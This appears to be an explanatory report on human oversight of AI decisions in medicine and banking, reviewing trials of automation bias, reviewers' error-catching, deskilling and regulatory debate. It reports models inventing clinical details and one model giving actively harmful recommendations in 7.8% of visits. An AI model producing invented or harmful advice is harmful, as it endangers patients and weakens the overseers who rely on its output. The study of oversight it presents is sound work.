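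A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested the common advice to show reviewers the source. The researchers built CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

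The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers, a large benefit. But oversight depends on how they did when CORA was wrong, which the published counts imply happened in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the doctors were right 48 times before seeing CORA's answer and only 31 times, or about a third, afterward.

Doctors kept the correct answer more often when they thought that CORA's citations didn't support its wrong one. In 25 of those 48 cases, the doctor thought that no citation supported the wrong answer, and kept the correct answer 23 times. In the other 23 cases, the doctor thought that at least one citation did, and kept the correct answer only eight times. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign these judgements at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer attractive may have been more willing to think that its citations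 supported it. But the pattern is a problem for any screen that puts a source beside a draft, because a passage on the right subject can look like proof of a claim it doesn't support.

If reviewers caught a third of the errors they saw instead of 70%, they would stop about 27 errors a day instead of 56 with the detector at its standard threshold. The doctors in Chanda's study were answering exam-style questions, so the one-third figure may not carry over to payments or prescriptions, but it does suggest that 70% is optimistic for plausible errors that come with a citation.

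### Why a reviewer can lower accuracy

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

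A newer analysis found a benefit from adding AI, but it makes an easier comparison, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find and combine studies as they appear. In its most recent run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on a similar scale. That comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a language model, but a bank deciding whether to put a reviewer behind a working model needs the comparison with the model alone.

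A little arithmetic explains how a reviewer can do harm. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer rejects for a wrong one. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × d > a × f

In Chanda's study, CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors (d = 34%), but they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (f = 10%), mostly because they kept their own mistaken first answer. CORA raised the doctors' accuracy by nearly 12 points, but they still scored about five points lower than CORA alone.

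The condition gets stricter as models improve. A reviewer who corrects 70% of errors has to reject fewer than 7.8% of right answers if the model is 90% accurate, and fewer than 0.7% if it is 99% accurate. These limits assume that all mistakes are equally harmful. If missing an error does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the limit for the 99% model rises from 0.7% to about 14%. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep a pharmacist checking a model's output for overdoses, even if the model is more accurate than the pharmacist, as long as a needless correction only causes a short delay.

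Reviewers who are weaker than the model also have difficulty telling when it is wrong. In Chanda's study, there were 219 decisions where only one of the doctor's first answer and CORA's answer was right, and CORA was right in 171 of them (78%). A doctor who always deferred to CORA would have improved on average but caught none of its errors. To do better, the doctor would need to recognise the 48 decisions that CORA got wrong. General skill may not be enough for this, but information that the model lacks can be, such as which antibiotic the patient is taking or what a supplier says on the phone.

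People also make the opposite mistake of not using a model's good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 US doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but didn't test either explanation. Current models are much stronger, so the gap between model and reviewer may now be wider.

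### When errors are rare

People are worse at finding things they seldom see. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues added confirmed cancers to the ordinary workload of a US breast-screening service, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half the women had cancer, they missed about 12%. The study didn't involve AI, but it is directly relevant to people who check a good model all day, because the model's errors are also rare.

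It also means that experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In the Qazi trial, half of the misleading group's cases contained errors. A doctor who notices one mistake in the first two cases has reason to check the rest more closely, while someone who has approved 500 correct payments has had no such warning.

Rare errors do less total damage, however, even if reviewers handle them badly. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a predictive model for lung tissue samples. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist clearly made a diagnosis worse by adopting its error. Diagnoses improved more often than they worsened. The trial is good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that the pathologists were good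 at catching its mistakes, because there were so few to catch.

Selecting cases for review may help reviewers stay attentive as well as reduce their workload. If a detector raises the share of real errors in the queue from 1% to 14%, reviewers see an error about every seven cases instead of every hundred. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a list with more cancers than usual could subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls an image abnormal. A similar effect on a payments team could lead it to block more honest customers.

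### Bank staff and discriminatory recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a biased AI system in lending and hiring. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The AI was predictive, not generative.

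The "loans" came from a game in which the researchers lent money to 528 members of the public, tripled it, and let each person decide how much to pay back. For the hiring half of the study, the same people added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. One group of professionals had no AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

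The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, their choices favoured women. The fair model removed that bias, but the generic model replaced it with a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, because the professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. I think this aversion makes the finding more worrying for anyone who hopes that sceptical staff are a safeguard.

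A slight influence on each choice changed the overall pattern because it always ran in the same direction. Nobody could have noticed it by looking at a single pair of applicants.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together, as well as testing the AI. A bank could monitor outcomes by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants across thousands of loan decisions.

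The game had small stakes, so it is a limited guide to real lending, where staff have training, targets and legal duties. It also used simple grades. A language model that wrote a persuasive paragraph about each applicant might influence staff more, or might give them more to question.

### Review in name only

All these experiments gave reviewers time to look at the case. But Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected using PxDx, a non-generative system that checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or procedure. When it wasn't, according to ProPublica, the doctors signed off the denials in batches, generally without opening the patient's file.

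At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or about two months of work for 80 full-time reviewers.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost tests. Cigna also said the patients had already been treated, which affects how much harm an error could do, since an insurer can reverse a refused payment on appeal. But a patient who doesn't appeal may have to pay the bill, and Cigna's reply doesn't show that the doctors exercised medical judgement.

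### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

A reviewer who takes over from a failed system needs to be able to do the work unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced non-generative software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. They analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software's introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

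Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study was observational. Nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so a change in the patients, the season or the clinics' routines could explain some or all of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss would last.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which wasn't significantly different from the starting figure. Among the experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3% before the AI period to 27.2% after it.

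Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working alone. But if a bank's payment agent failed during normal use, its staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, without time to recover their skills. The Norwegian result is also less certain because some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss.

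### Which remedies have trial evidence?

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), another trial by Qazi's team, is the most direct test of a remedy for language models. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

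The doctors got both aids together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light also gave the doctors new information as well as prompting them to slow down, because it was based on the average rating from three other language models. If all three made the same mistake as the first model, a green light could make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

Most evidence for slowing people down comes from members of the public. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for its suggestion, some had to answer first, and some had to click to see it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these obstacles than when a suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

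The evidence that answering first helps is weaker for doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 US doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after answering on their own. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial measured average performance, not whether doctors caught mistakes.

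Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis was following the answers that doctors had pasted in. A hospital that asks for the doctor's view first should therefore hide it from the model until the model has answered. Doctors who answer first may still give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. All the doctors in Chanda's study had answered first, and when CORA was wrong they gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers.

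AI explanations have often failed to help people who can't verify them. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Feedback may make explanations more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with better joint results in studies where people were told whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results in studies where they weren't. Other differences between the studies could explain this pattern, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

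Feedback is also hard to give on the decisions where it would matter most. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Planted errors could give reviewers quick feedback and more frequent errors to find. Airports already use a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. In laboratory searches of simulated luggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. This supports the principle, but isn't evidence that it works with language models. The trials by Qazi's team used planted errors to measure doctors' performance, not to improve it. A hospital using planted errors would also need a reliable way to remove a planted overdose before it reached a patient.

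Tracking approval rates has the weakest support of these remedies. Sánchez recommends evaluating rates of disagreement and override as safety indicators, but says this proposal still needs testing. Approval rates and review times can at most suggest that a reviewer is careless. To learn whether a reviewer who spends four minutes on each case catches errors, a bank or hospital has to include some cases where it already knows the AI's answer is wrong.

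## What happened when clinics varied the amount of human review?

Experiments with planted errors show how reviewers behave, but not how changing the amount of review affects patients. The best evidence on that comes from a Swedish breast-screening programme, which cut radiologists' reading by 44% with no sign that it missed more cancers. Two studies of language models instead changed whether the clinician or the model acts first. Google had physicians approve a chatbot's advice before simulated patients could see it. A Kenyan clinic network let clinicians decide first and had a model check their work.

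### One radiologist or two

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The software, Transpara, gave radiologists decision support and scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara, which isn't generative, as a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to analyse images.

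A 44% cut implies about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly one scan in eight got a second reader.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

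*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports the detection rates and the workload figure, and epocrates reports the accuracy of double reading. False alarms didn't rise significantly. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which false alarms affected 1.5% of women in both groups.

The second row gives the best evidence of what lighter review missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They designed the trial to test whether AI support was worse than double reading by more than a preset margin, and found that it was not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast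 cancers* goes further and reports a 12% reduction in these cancers. But the rates correspond to about 82 women with AI support and 93 with double reading, a difference that could be due to chance.

Screening also found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have shown up at the next screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. According to the expert paper, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. It will take much longer to learn whether fewer women die.

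In MASAI, the AI group had fewer second readers but also had decision support, so the trial can't show that a second reader adds nothing. It also doesn't support leaving low-scoring scans unread. In a separate retrospective study, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The other 13% were in scans that MASAI would have sent to one radiologist, and that nobody would have read without that radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a software update can change which women get a second reader.

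The trial is still relevant to generative models, because a hospital or bank could also reserve its second reviewer for the outputs most likely to be wrong. Missing a cancer is serious whatever the scan's score, so every scan belongs in the same impact tier, and clinics use the score only to decide how much review each scan gets within that tier. This approach depends on a score that separates risky cases from safe ones. Evidence from thousands of confirmed cancers supports Transpara's score, whereas a language model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its output is correct.

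### A physician approves the chatbot's advice

AMIE is Google's research system for medical conversations, built on its Gemini language models. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews patients but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or referral. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary. After the interview, AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

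This puts the approval gate at the point where advice would reach the patient, so the interview itself can run without a supervisor.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The same actor went through each scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were barred from giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing whether a person or AMIE had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

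| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (as judged by an AI) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Message released, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

The comparison probably favors AMIE, because physicians usually explain their thinking as they go, and those in the study had no training in withholding it or in interviewing by text. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. What counts as "individual advice" is also unclear. Three people who labelled AMIE's replies in earlier conversations agreed only 80% of the time.

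Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AMIE case than conducting a full consultation by text, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. They took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

More troubling, the physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits helped more often, in 17–20% of scenarios, when a clinician had done the interview. This difference is expected when AMIE's drafts are more accurate, because they leave fewer errors to fix. Independent raters also thought that physicians had not made the right edits to 43% of AMIE's messages.

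In the approval step, reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, often added advice to seek more urgent care, and improved the follow-up plans. Ratings of the diagnosis reflect little of this. But the results give no reason to assume that a physician's approval improves a draft that is already good.

Actors are also easier to interview than patients. They know their symptoms from a script, and a late answer doesn't harm them. A text chat also leaves out the physical examination. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

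### AMIE with real patients

Google and a Boston hospital later tried AMIE on real patients with a different form of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with a newer version up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers. A physician watched every chat live over screen sharing, could stop it if it risked harm, and corrected any mistakes with the patient right afterwards.

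The physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats. They spoke to the patient on three occasions, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. The absence of stops is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

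Of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, 88 had a final diagnosis that was on AMIE's list or very close to something on it. AMIE had ranked it first for 55 of them. The appointment was therefore an important second check, but treating clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand.

Having one physician supervise each chat live saves no staff time, so it suits early testing better than routine care. The study also had no comparison group. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a nationwide randomised study with the US provider Included Health is ongoing.

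### The clinician decides and the model checks

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. With Penda's AI Consult tool, the officer interviews the patient and makes the decisions while GPT-4o checks the record in the background, which is the reverse of AMIE's order.

Each time the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the original decision.

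Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the checks were hard to time. Penda first considered checking the record when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda moved the checks earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

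Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its officers at 15 clinics and compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of the records. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, and they judged only the written record. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without the tool.

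The tool made little difference in the first month. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, which could be chance, and officers with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then had experienced users coach the others, tracked how each officer responded to warnings, and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among those without it.

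Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster and improved its instructions during the first month. The method also carries a risk, because an officer whose manager tracks unresolved warnings has a reason to accept a wrong one.

The study found no clear benefit to patients' health. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

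Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who had no access to the tool. The tool had raised red warnings, but nobody could see them. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout. The tool had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the warning.

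OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Most of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

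Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

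The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping to find an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A child sent home with such a defect might not become ill within 14 days.

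Agweyu and colleagues also had Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 red warnings. The physicians judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Making a warning compulsory can't ensure that officers weigh the advice. The trial also offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why the tool's effect on patients was small or absent.

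Officers can also follow harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a safety study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted them fully or partly in 59% of those visits, or about 4.6% of all visits, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Korom's study could have missed advice like this because it relied on staff to report incidents.

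The Gates Foundation funded Agweyu's trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### When does a person have to act first?

| Study | What the AI did by itself | What a person did | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Scored scans and set the number of readers | Read every scan | AI-supported reading with double reading |
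| Guardrailed AMIE | Interviewed the patient | Edited and approved the advice | AMIE with clinicians as interviewers |
| AMIE in Boston | Interviewed the patient and suggested diagnoses | Watched live, ready to interrupt | No comparison group |
| AI Consult | Checked the record and raised warnings | Made every decision | Officers with and without the tool |

None of these studies compared an AI system that acts alone with one that waits for human review. Utah's plan to send AI prescription renewals to a pharmacy before a doctor reviews them therefore goes beyond what they tested. MASAI supports going from two reviewers to one when a well-tested score indicates low risk, but it did not test removing the remaining reviewer.

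The AMIE studies suggest that a model can collect information before a clinician is involved if the patient can wait for advice. Someone who mentions crushing chest pain can't wait in a physician's queue, so even an interview needs an immediate route to emergency care. The reviewing physicians in the simulated trial complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

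Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. Review within that time is probably soon enough for advice about a mild rash, but too late for a patient about to take the wrong dose.

The order of steps in AI Consult suits urgent work better, because the clinician doesn't have to wait for approval and can carry on if the software fails. But it protects patients only if the warning arrives before the treatment and the clinician takes it seriously.

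There is less evidence from finance on this question. Neither the Joint Research Centre's lending game nor the multinational bank's fraud figures are a public trial of human review with real customers. A closer equivalent may exist, since banks can test their own procedures without publishing the results.

A bank could adapt MASAI's design by randomly assigning low-scoring payments to one or two reviewers and counting the wrong payments that got through. If one reviewer let through 15 wrong payments in every 10,000 and two reviewers let through 10, the bank would need about 80,000 payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four minutes each, the reviews would take 16,000 hours, though the bank would be doing much of that work anyway. Most of the errors would probably be discovered within weeks or months, whereas MASAI needed two years of follow-up for missed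 cancers to appear.

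## Should a person approve every high-impact decision?

Some regulators doubt it. In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, as Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported. The article's first version opened with regulators warning that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they had the technology. (That version named IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Board.)

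In February, industry participants told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as AI spread, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

An "inadequate" safeguard can still be useful, and the Board's final guidance in October called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk agents. Much of the dispute is about which decisions need approval and what a firm should do if it can't show that its reviewers catch errors.

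### What approval offers

The main argument for requiring a person's approval when harm can't be undone is that a reviewer can prevent it. For example, a reviewer can stop an agent from sending a customer's savings to a criminal, while an audit can only establish afterwards that it happened. A reviewer can also notice a problem that the people who wrote the system's limits never thought of.

Another argument for human approval is that the affected person deserves a decision from someone who can listen. A loan applicant may want to explain that they missed three payments while in hospital, but a reviewer who approves the refusal usually doesn't speak to them. The applicant needs a phone call before the decision or an appeal after it, and a bank could offer either without having someone approve every refusal.

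If reviewers approve decisions without really checking them, that could be a reason to improve reviews instead of dropping them. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues that a partly automated decision can amount to a fully automated one if an official rubber-stamps a score, and that the law should require genuine oversight. This is a good argument against a bank rushing its reviewers to save money, but it doesn't help the bank that monitors 80 million signals a day for fraud, far too many for people to check.

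That bank has people approve rules instead. Its agent proposes ways to detect fraud, and the fraud team approves each new rule before it goes live, according to The Asian Banker. One approval then covers millions of decisions, so a rule that wrongly blocked even 0.01% of the signals would affect 8,000 a day. The team therefore needs to test each rule on past transactions as well as read it.

### What the banks asked for

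JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Board in July 2026, calls human-in-the-loop oversight "an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions". But the bank thinks human review has practical limits when agents work through many steps or with other agents. It wants firms to decide in advance when an agent must stop or ask, based on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. Before each action took effect, software would check that the agent was authorized to take it. If something went wrong, a circuit breaker could pause the agent, return it to a safe state or hand the work to a person.

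JPMorgan separates oversight from accountability. A named person should answer for the system and its approved use, even if nobody reviews each output.

GFMA, the association of financial firms, asked the Board to avoid any wording that could require human oversight in all circumstances. For lower-risk and internal uses, it prefers automated alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing over manual reviews that add no value. It also wants regulators to judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists.

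Banks pay human reviewers, so they have a financial interest in needing fewer of them. Neither response gives figures on how many errors the automated alternatives catch, and GFMA's test of effectiveness should apply to those alternatives too. JPMorgan's support for human approval of irreversible actions carries more weight because it commits the bank to paying for reviewers.

### Who takes the blame

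Supporters of approval also argue that a signature makes responsibility clear. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains how a signature could instead put responsibility on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

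One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level either. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

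The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. News reports still blamed human error. The case is also evidence that the power to override an automatic system isn't always a safeguard, since the automatic pumps were working correctly until people intervened.

A bank could recreate this on a small scale. Suppose a reviewer has two minutes to check each payment and sees only the agent's summary, which omits a change of account number. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the reviewer is on record as having approved it, although the person who designed the screen had more control over the result.

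However, operators are sometimes at fault. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent.

It makes more sense to match responsibility to control than to remove the reviewer, because without a reviewer the blame might fall on nobody. A reviewer who has the time and instructions to phone a supplier should answer for not calling, and the manager who allowed only two minutes for the review should answer for that limit. JPMorgan's named owner would help if that person could stop the system.

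The law may not be clear enough for this yet. Rundle argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, and that the UK regulator's recent examples of good practice do little to clarify what it expects. Banks also depend on model developers for information. GFMA points out that most of the large language models financial firms use come from a few providers that don't give access to their training data or testing methods, so a bank could itself end up taking the blame for its supplier's failures. JPMorgan wants policymakers to expect minimum controls and more transparency from suppliers. That seems fair, although a bank that can't get enough information to supervise a model can also choose not to use it for irreversible decisions.

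### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or rejecting the algorithm. This creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers avoid accountability.

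Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the system only if the justification was approved. Banks and private hospitals have no equivalent of this public review, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

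Walter (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the EU's AI Act, and would use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. This leaves open what to do without that proof. Under Green's first stage, a bank could not simply remove the reviewer and let the system run, because it would also have to justify using the system. If an error could kill someone and nobody has shown that reviewers catch it, the missing evidence should count against using the AI as well as against relying on the reviewer.

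One reply is that imperfect review still has value. The dermatology doctors were poor overseers, resisting only about a third of a language model's wrong answers, but even that helps if they don't change too many right answers to wrong ones. Another reply is that a hospital can't measure its reviewers' performance until it has reviewers. It could meet Green's demand by testing them on past cases before any of the model's drafts reach patients.

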